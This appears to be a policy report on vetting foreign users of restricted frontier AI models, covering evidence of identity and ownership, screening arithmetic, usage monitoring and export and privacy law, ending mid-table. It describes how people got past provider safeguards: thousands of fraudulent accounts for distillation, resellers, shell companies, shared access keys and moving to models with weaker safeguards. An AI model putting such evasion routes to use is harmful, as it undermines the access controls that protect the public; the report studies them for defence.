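Suppose an engineer in Copenhagen logs in to a restricted model. The provider may need to know the engineer's identity, citizenship and location, who owns their employer, and what they are doing with the model. Different bodies hold the evidence for these facts, and proof of one is often poor evidence for the others.

### Five facts and their evidence

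| Fact | Main evidence | Who can supply it | Main weakness abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo document, matched to a live photo | A government issues the document; a verification company checks it | Documents vary in quality, and a private company usually can't consult the issuer's records |
| Nationality | Passport or national identity card | The country of citizenship | One document can't rule out a second citizenship |
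| Location | Internet address, device signals, payment details | Network operators, device makers, banks | Traffic can pass through another country |
| Ownership | Company registers and filings | Registries and the company itself | The parent may be in a country with incomplete records |
| Actual use | Requests, answers and account records | The provider | The record stops where the output leaves the service |

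Identity checks are the most developed. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need an original government document and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, temporary papers and digital identity documents. Most modern passports contain a chip with data digitally signed by the issuing state, so a checker in any country can read the chip to detect whether the data has been altered. Anthropic's instructions mention photos of the document but not the chip.

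People can get genuine identity documents by submitting false ones. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that an undercover investigator had used counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents to get four genuine US passports.

An identity check doesn't necessarily establish nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which governments also issue to foreign residents. A passport is better evidence, but it doesn't settle a person's status under US export rules, which exempt permanent residents. An Indian engineer who lives permanently in California may carry only an Indian passport and still be exempt, so a provider would need to see residence papers as well as passports. Rozenshtein (2026) makes the same distinction about Anthropic's own staff in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writing that a control on model weights would affect only those who are neither citizens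 nor lawful permanent residents.

Nobody certifies a person's current location, so providers infer it from technical signals. Those inferences can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributes their use to Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing.

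Some access rules depend on where a customer's parent company is based instead of where the customer is. Anthropic, for example, does not sell model access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since 19 November, US rules have also required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, as Morrison Foerster explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. The rule covers chips and not models, but data centres now have to establish where a customer's ultimate parent is based, as a model provider would under an ownership test.

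A register can confirm that a company exists without revealing who controls it. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. A real person can also falsely claim to work for a real company. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that OpenAI would ask developers to prove their affiliation and would tie each one to a single organisation.

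A provider can directly observe only how its model is used, wherever the user is. But its logs may not show whether the owner of a system agreed to a test, or where an answer went next. *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, points out that nothing in the June directive stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

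The directive of 12 June depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic had never collected. Signing up involved an email address, an internet address and a registration form with no question about nationality, according to R Street. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic said the order amounted to recalling a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Checking even 100 million of them in 90 minutes would have required more than 18,000 checks a second.

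Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality. This would have been much faster, but anyone who wanted to keep access had a reason to lie, and Anthropic faced penalties for serving foreign nationals without a licence.

Users at business customers were even harder to verify. Anthropic might know that a request came from a bank's software without knowing which employee had prompted it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign staff could reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, autonomous agents and other companies' platforms. Some of these systems might switch to the latest model automatically. A bank would have had to trace all such connections before it could tell Anthropic who was using the model.

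R Street calls compliance "completely impossible", which is fair for a same-day order covering the general public but not for every nationality rule. A scheme with 2,000 vetted users could collect passports and residence papers before admitting anyone. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by exempting the listed organisations' foreign employees too, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

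Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. HSF Kramer presumes that the directive was the reason, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an Anthropic employee said the company's identity verification policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". The two accounts may concern different parts of the policy. Anthropic may not yet have the data for existing users, so a second order at short notice could force the same shutdown.

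### Screening a million applicants

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when few applicants are malicious. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to a scheme and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are hypothetical, and they give:

- malicious applicants flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- honest applicants flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
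- total flagged: 10,094
- malicious applicants admitted: 5

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged applicants is malicious. The check correctly clears 99% of honest applicants, but there are so many of them that a provider that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about 105 honest applicants for each malicious one.

The admitted group is much safer than the original pool, with 5 malicious members among 989,906. But five people may be enough to do serious damage, and the calculation assumes that each person applies once. If every fraudulent application has a 5% chance of success, an organisation that applies 20,000 times under different names will get about 1,000 accounts. Preventing repeat applications may therefore matter more than raising the check's detection rate from 95% to 97%.

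A second check can help in two ways, depending on how the provider combines the results. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and that its mistakes are independent of the first's.

| Who the provider refuses | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anyone who fails the first check | 5 | 9,999 |
| Only people who fail both checks | about 10 | about 100 |
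| Anyone who fails either check | 0.25 on average | about 19,900 |

If the provider refuses only people who fail both checks, almost half of those it refuses are malicious, but it admits about twice as many attackers as before. Refusing anyone who fails either check stops nearly all the attackers but also turns away twice as many honest applicants as before. As with the admission threshold discussed earlier, the choice depends on how much harm one malicious user could do.

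Independent checks are hard to achieve because a forged passport that deceives one company will often deceive another. If both companies always make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing. A provider learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a call to the applicant's employer or a record of published security research. It can also monitor what the user does after gaining access.

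### Checks after admission

Login tied to hardware, such as OpenAI's physical key, stops a thief who has only a password, but the owner can still lend the key to a colleague. Software that sends requests automatically usually relies instead on an access key, a secret string of characters that works for anyone who copies it unless the provider adds other controls. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a victim's AI access keys and used one of them, which belonged to a genuine account, to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

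Usage logs let a provider look for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting answers to train another model. The provider has to keep the data to find such patterns. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and has acknowledged that this "carries real costs" with customers.

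Providers also use classifiers, which estimate how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. Shah and colleagues describe versions that use a model's internal activity as well as its text, and suggest restricting users who often trigger them. Classifiers have the same base-rate problem on a larger scale. One that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of 10 million harmless daily requests would give staff 10,000 false alarms a day.

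Anthropic reduces the problem by using monitoring to decide whose identity to check. When it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This resembles the rule in the table that refuses only people who fail both checks. It spares most honest users from having to show a document, but it also spares any attacker who triggers no alarm.

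Customer audits could provide information that the logs lack. An auditor could visit a customer, ask who uses an account and see the contracts that authorise its security tests. For physical exports, officials can track serial numbers, assess storage sites and visit to confirm that the buyer still has the goods. Providers can cut off hosted access at any time, a form of control that R Street underrates when it argues that export controls work only where such physical checkpoints exist. OpenAI's published terms give it no right to visit customers, so routine customer audits are only an idea in its programme.

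Providers already share some reports of misuse. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and other companies' observations have helped it identify who was behind a group of accounts. Sharing matters because a user blocked by one provider can try another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's cyber capabilities but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

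A shared list of rejected people would go further than technical indicators, but it would face data-protection limits, which the next section covers. It would also spread mistakes. In the example above, one faulty check could lead every provider to shut out 9,999 honest people.

### When the account holder is not the user

An account can serve people the provider has never checked. In the simplest case, colleagues share a login and the records show only the one approved engineer. Separate accounts make sharing easier to notice, but a company can still put the model behind an internal tool that sends every request under the company's name.

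Resellers add another company between the provider and the user. An authorised reseller can check its customers and pass the results to the provider, which then depends on the quality of those checks. An unauthorised reseller has reason to hide its customers. Some resellers also save and sell the model's answers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, which gave it the model's output without needing an account for those exchanges.

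When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the platform may know who pays, while the model's developer may know more about suspicious requests. Neither has both kinds of information unless they share it. Anthropic found networks that spread their traffic across its own service and several cloud platforms, so closing one account, or even cutting off access through one service, did not stop them.

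AI agents make it harder to verify who is using a model, because an agent's requests carry the identity of the account it runs under even when someone else gave the instructions. If a Danish engineer's agent takes a task from a colleague in India, or from another company's agent, the provider may have a record of only the Danish engineer. Each agent could attach a signed record of the person it was acting for, and the provider could refuse requests without one. This would need a common standard, and every company whose agents handle a task would have to keep honest records.

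### Failures on record

The largest documented failures involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. A single network had managed over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic later reported larger campaigns.

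| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
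| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. The earlier one comes from a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

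In the campaign described in the letter, accounts averaged about 26 requests a day each, no more than a busy ordinary user might send, which helps explain why they were hard to spot individually. Alibaba's later campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak, just over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Some accounts in the second group had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing who was using an account at one time did not show who had used it before.

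Anthropic says it matched internet addresses, request data and other technical evidence to particular companies, and in some cases to named researchers. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in showing that they copy American models. But the figures also show how many fraudulent accounts got past its own defences, and they include only the accounts it found.

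These cases involved ordinary sign-up, so they don't directly show how often trusted access fails. As of September, Anthropic had not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were closed to the public. Vetting may have kept these developers out, or they may have chosen easier targets. However, the February account lists security research programmes among the routes people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts, which is a warning for trusted access. Anthropic had since tightened its checks on these programmes.

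Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models, so even the customers did not know which model they were using. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu and asked for an analysis of the person's behaviour. The account details did not identify this customer, and Anthropic learned about them from the content of the requests.

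### Checking another authority's vetting

If the United States accepted Danish vetting of a hospital, it would need a way to check that Denmark was vetting well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between setting rules, enforcing them, and verifying that people complied. Its proposal concerns the computing power used to train AI, and draws on the inspection of nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. For access to models, setting rules would mean agreeing who qualifies, enforcement would mean refusing everyone else, and verification would mean checking afterwards that the vetting authority had followed the agreement.

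There is no public sign that governments use any of the methods below to check each other's vetting of AI users, although all of them have some use in other fields.

| Method | Existing use | Status for vetting AI users across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Arms control and customs | Possible model, not in use |
| Shared test cases | Undercover tests of passport offices | Possible model, not in use |
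| Tamper-evident logs | Public records of website security certificates | Possible model, not in use |
| Independent auditors | Company accounts and data-centre security | Proposed for evaluating models; not in use for checking users |
| Credentials that prove one attribute | Digital identity wallets and some mobile driving licences | Possible model; Anthropic's identity check refuses digital documents |

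American officials could inspect a random sample of Danish files and ask why the authority had approved each applicant. This would expose missing documents and careless reasoning, but it could not prove that errors were very rare. If a share p of a large set of files is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen files contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in 100 files can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are faulty, the inspector would need to find no faults in about 3,000 files, and a small country might never approve that many organisations.

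The two governments could also write a shared set of fictional applications, some with forged papers or hidden owners, and compare how their authorities handled them. This would measure errors directly without revealing any real applicant's data. Officials might take more care if they recognised a test, so some cases would have to arrive unannounced. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the people who test a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in more effort than they do. It would make sense to give similar advantages to whoever writes the fictional applications.

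Tamper-evident logs could stop an authority from secretly rewriting its records before an inspection. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry alters every code after it. Denmark could send the latest code to Washington each day without revealing the entries themselves. An inspector could later recalculate the codes, and a mismatch with those Denmark had sent would mean someone had changed the record. The log would not show whether an official had written a false entry or left something out.

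The same methods could apply to a provider. The US government already takes part in Anthropic's vetting for the highest tier, so it can see at least some decisions as the company makes them. The published arrangements give foreign governments no comparable role. Providers may also resist letting others inspect their files, since customers' names are often confidential and a list of organisations with access to powerful cyber models would be valuable to attackers.

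An independent auditor could examine the files and give the foreign government only the findings. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes several competing evaluators, accredited by a new US agency, to reduce the risk that industry captures any of them. Allies would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and eventually align their export controls. But these evaluators would assess models, and checking whether a hospital's contractor is genuine takes different skills. The US testing centre CAISI, which Rasser wants to build on, had only about 30 staff in July.

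### Proving one fact at a time

A scheme that needs only one fact, such as nationality, often collects all the details on a passport. An outside company usually stores this sensitive data. The Next Web reported that a security incident involving Persona, which checks identities for Anthropic and OpenAI, had left roughly 2,500 files accessible, though it was unclear how sensitive they were.

Digital credentials could reduce the amount of data that changes hands:

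1. A government checks a person's documents and puts a digitally signed record of their details on their phone.
2. The provider asks one question, such as whether the person is a citizen of an EU country.
3. The phone sends the answer with a mathematical proof that the signed record supports it. It does not send the name, date of birth or document number.
4. The provider checks the proof against a key that the government has published. It does not have to contact the government, which therefore need not learn what the person is using.

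Simpler systems disclose a single signed detail, such as "nationality: Danish". More advanced ones, called zero-knowledge proofs, can show that someone is a citizen of one of ten approved countries without revealing which. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by around the end of 2026, and the wallet's standard identity data includes nationality. But a provider would have to accept the wallet, and Anthropic's current rules exclude digital documents.

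Credentials could also help prevent mass sign-ups. A person's wallet could generate a different code for each provider but always give the same provider the same code. The provider could then limit each person to one account, and keep out anyone it had banned, without knowing their name. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because the provider could not give police a name after serious misuse. A court or independent body could hold the means of revealing the name, but users would then have to trust that body.

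A proof of nationality would not show where a person is, who owns their employer or what they plan to do, and an approved user could still lend someone the phone. The provider would also have to decide which governments' signatures to accept. A government that wanted its own hackers in a scheme could issue them valid credentials in invented names. The provider's check would confirm that the government had signed the credential, but not that the named person existed.

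## Which laws apply, and who can enforce them abroad?

A provider that knows a user is a foreigner abroad must still work out whether any law forbids serving them. US law is unsettled on this question for hosted models, and some other countries' laws could require a provider to do what the US government forbids.

### What US export law requires

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS, the department's export control bureau, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the company is exporting it or doing something the regulations treat as exporting, and a rule or order requires a licence for that export. Critics of the June directive against Anthropic dispute all three points.

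The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department fairly regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and often follows them with a broader public rule. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

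Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the regulations that covers the risk of an item reaching military intelligence bodies in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. The reasoning is hard to apply to a Canadian hospital, for example. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

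### Model weights and answers

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls a model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so controlling weights would not stop foreigners from using the model. BIS repealed its general control on weights in November, but it could still restrict a particular company's weights by letter.

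A model's answer can also be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security considers this clear under existing law. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that arms export rules would probably control in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so it did not establish that they were correct.

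The rules exempt public information, and much of what a model writes repeats it. Just Security points out that a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a reply to one user is not a publication.

If a model's answer is an export, Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that develops and runs the model, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. In 2009, BIS advised that a cloud provider does not export the data its customers produce on rented computers. That advice gives an AI company less protection, because the company supplies the model that generates the answer, whereas the cloud customers ran their own programs, which the provider could not see.

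The June directive does not fit this theory well, because it restricted two whole models without mentioning any category of answer. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend it as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

### Remote use of a model

Most foreign customers only send requests and read the replies. BIS has long told companies that similar services are not exports. DeButts (2014) counts three advisory opinions on the subject, and Mayer Brown reports that they are still on the BIS website and that companies widely rely on them.

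In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that selling computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore has no duty to ask about users' nationality. There is an exception for anyone who knows that a service will directly assist certain weapons programmes. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading. It found "no export of software", but added that there "may be export of technology".

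That qualification leaves the government some room. Advisory opinions also depend on the facts each applicant describes, and none of these applicants described a frontier model. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that there were "probably ways" to regulate remote use but that it was unclear how the pieces fitted together. The Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on US business.

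The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, so the government would have to show that using a model releases one of these. Harvard Law Review expects the government to cite distillation, in which people train a new model on an existing model's answers. It counters that the regulations exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release.

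Anthropic's reports of distillation campaigns with more than 150 million exchanges weaken this reply, because they show that extraction is more than theoretical. The reports justify action against networks that send enormous numbers of requests, but they are a poor reason to treat one question from a Canadian programmer as a release of the whole model.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill supports their reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

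On the current texts, the stronger argument is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Fable 5 might qualify for an exemption for widely disseminated software. It is hard to argue both that using Fable 5 did not release it to anyone and that public use disseminated it.

The government could seek a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models in a holding category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know which models were covered. This would not settle whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. US sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis, partly because the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials".

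### Free speech and the Legion lawsuit

In the 1990s, EFF, a US digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns, especially when officials impose them without clear standards.

The encryption cases are most relevant to open-weight models, because their developers want to publish the weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 as a service and published no code, so its users would have to argue that the directive prevented them from receiving information. The government could answer that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers.

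Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and US company that builds tools for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials.

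The Commerce Department lifted its controls a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether access is an export. Future directives will also be difficult to challenge. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger would mainly have to show that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

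### The rule on remote access to chips

BIS took a more cautious approach to AI chips. Under its rule of 19 November, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are for data centres that serve companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies when a data centre gives these customers more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

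The customer in this arrangement buys a service and never receives a chip, but the licence requirement still applies to a physical item. BIS also anticipated several ways around the rule:

- The rule covers a later change of use, so a data centre cannot import chips for a permitted customer and then rent them to a Chinese one.
- Linked data centres count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large customer between sites.
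- US chips remain covered when someone builds them into a foreign-made machine.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without completely overturning it. Both sides of the argument about hosted models can therefore cite the rule. BIS has shown that it can regulate a service through the equipment that provides it. But it wrote a detailed rule about chips instead of declaring remote use to be an export, which suggests that it thought a physical item was necessary.

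If a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, the rule applies because the chips' combined score is about 15.8 million. If the same subsidiary instead sends requests to an American model running in Virginia on chips that never left the United States, the rule does not appear to apply. The government would again have to argue that using the model is an export.

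### European powers to examine models

A provider that obeys US law may break another country's law. The two laws conflict only if both are in force and require incompatible things of the same company.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including one based in the United States. Offering a model through an online interface can count as placing it on the market.

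Article 91 lets the Commission demand technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

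Most of the people who would do this testing are foreign nationals under US law. If the US issued another directive like the one in June, a provider would need a US licence before giving them access, but the Commission could fine it for refusing them access. This conflict did not arise in June because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, but a new US directive could create it immediately.

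The provider might argue that it had reserved the model for American organisations and never placed it on the EU market. That would be harder to argue for Mythos 5.1, which shares an underlying model with the publicly available Fable 5.1. The AI Act's enforcement powers could reduce access, since the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but they would not give a European hospital an account.

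### Privacy limits on identity checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It permits identity checks, but a company needs a recognised legal basis and can collect only the data necessary for its purpose. One such basis is a "legal obligation", but a duty under US law does not count because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. A provider would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it would have to weigh against the applicant's rights.

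Software that matches a selfie to a passport photo processes biometric data, which usually requires the applicant's explicit consent. The applicant must be free to refuse, so the provider may need to offer another way of proving identity. These rules affect how a provider checks users but rarely prevent it from checking them. A US order could conflict with these rules if it requires more data than the purpose justifies, such as copies of every user's passport when proof of citizenship would do.

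A list of rejected applicants shared between providers would be harder to justify. Each company would need its own legal basis for receiving the names. If the list described people as suspected criminals, it could also fall under Article 10, which largely reserves data about criminal offences for official authorities and for uses that the law specifically authorises.

Transferring users' personal data to governments can subject a provider to conflicting laws. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. If a US agency ordered a provider to name the European users of a cyber model, the provider could face US penalties for refusing, or an EU fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for complying without another legal ground for the transfer. Anthropic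 promised the US government in June that it would report malicious activity. Such reports would avoid this conflict if they described attack techniques without identifying anyone.

### Nationality discrimination

Britain has the broadest relevant ban on nationality discrimination. Its Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and applies to services offered to the public. If a provider let an American in London use a model but refused a British neighbour because of citizenship, that would normally be direct discrimination, which a company can't justify however good its reason. The Act exempts some discrimination that British law or ministers require, but not discrimination that a US order requires. If a US order made a provider sort its British customers by citizenship, it would conflict with the Act, although a court might first have to decide whether the Act covered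 a service run from abroad. Anthropic avoided this conflict in June by switching its models off for everyone.

The EU's general ban on nationality discrimination mainly protects citizens of one member state from worse treatment than citizens of another, so a US order that excluded all Europeans would probably not breach it. A list that treated member states differently could cause more trouble. The EU's geo-blocking regulation forbids traders to set different general terms of access for customers based on their nationality, residence or place of establishment within the EU. A provider could break it by accepting Danish companies and rejecting Polish ones, as a list like the AI Diffusion Rule's might require. A US restriction would not excuse the provider, because the exemption for legal prohibitions covers only EU law and member states' laws. This conflict is hypothetical, since no such list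 is in force for models. The regulation also doesn't cover individually negotiated contracts, so the highest access tiers might be exempt.

In the United States, federal law protects permanent residents and refugees from employment discrimination based on citizenship status, and export rules do not treat them as foreign persons. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that included demanding foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents. Federal discrimination law makes an exception when another federal rule requires the restriction, so an AI company would conflict with it only by restricting more employees than the export rule did.

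### Blocking rules and trade law

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them claim compensation for losses those laws cause. It applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which are mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Export Control Reform Act is not on the list, so the June directive did not conflict with the statute. The EU could add the Act, but the statute would still not cover an American provider's parent company. It would cover an Irish subsidiary that handled European customers. That subsidiary could already face a narrow conflict if it refused a customer because of the listed sanctions on Iran.

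Trade law helps allies even less. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services mainly protects foreign suppliers, whereas a French bank seeking an American model is a customer. The organization's agreement on goods bans most export restrictions, but a hosted model probably doesn't count as a good. Both agreements also let a government take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an international emergency.

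The United States maintains that each government can decide for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, and in 2022 other panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had defended on security grounds. The United States appealed, which left the rulings without effect because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The June directive could in theory conflict with WTO rules, but only governments can bring WTO cases, and even a successful one would not quickly restore a bank's access.

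### Which penalties reach a user abroad

The power to make a rule and the power to enforce it often belong to different bodies. The table ranks enforcement methods by how many foreign users each can affect.

| Rank | Means | Who it can reach | Main limit |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting off access | Any user of a hosted model, in any country | It can't retrieve answers that the user has saved |
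| 2 | Penalties on the provider | Any provider with staff, assets or sales in the country, and all its users indirectly | It has little effect on developers abroad or on downloaded models |
| 3 | Contract claims | Customers who signed a contract and have assets | Affiliates and thieves have signed nothing |
| 4 | Cooperation between authorities | Suspects and evidence in countries willing to help | It is slow and usually requires a crime in both countries |
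| 5 | Penalties on the foreign user | People who travel to the country or depend on its banks and suppliers | Other countries rarely enforce them |

Closing an account is the only means of enforcement that works equally well everywhere, because a provider can do it in minutes without asking a court in the user's country.

Penalties on the provider come second because they can make it cut off users whom a government could never reach directly. A deliberate violation of the US Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Faced with such penalties, Anthropic cut off all its users worldwide within hours. The EU also has leverage over American providers because they sell in Europe. Neither the EU nor the US has the same leverage over a Chinese developer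 that publishes its weights and has no business in the West.

Enforcing a contract claim depends on where the customer keeps its money, because courts do not automatically enforce another country's judgments. Arbitration decisions are easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to recognise these decisions in most cases.

Police in the user's country can seize a computer or make an arrest at the request of American investigators, even if the user has not signed any agreement. But formal requests for evidence often take months, and the partner government may refuse.

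A government acting alone can charge a foreign user but usually has to wait for them to travel before it can arrest them. Courts generally do not collect another state's fines. The United States can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods and technology. This would matter much more to a manufacturer that needs American chips than to a criminal gang.

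### When a vetted company shares its access

Suppose a Danish engineering company has Red access, OpenAI's higher tier, but its sister company in Brazil never applied. A Danish manager gives the Brazilian team an access key and sends the team's requests through the company's network in Denmark, so that they come from an approved internet address. The team uses the model to test a Brazilian port's computers.

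The Danish company has the best evidence because its network records show the connections from Brazil. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which business units and jurisdictions could reach Anthropic's restricted models, directly or indirectly. Similar mapping would expose the shared key. The company would then have to tell OpenAI, but the manager responsible has a reason not to.

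| Who might act | How they might find out | What they could do | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
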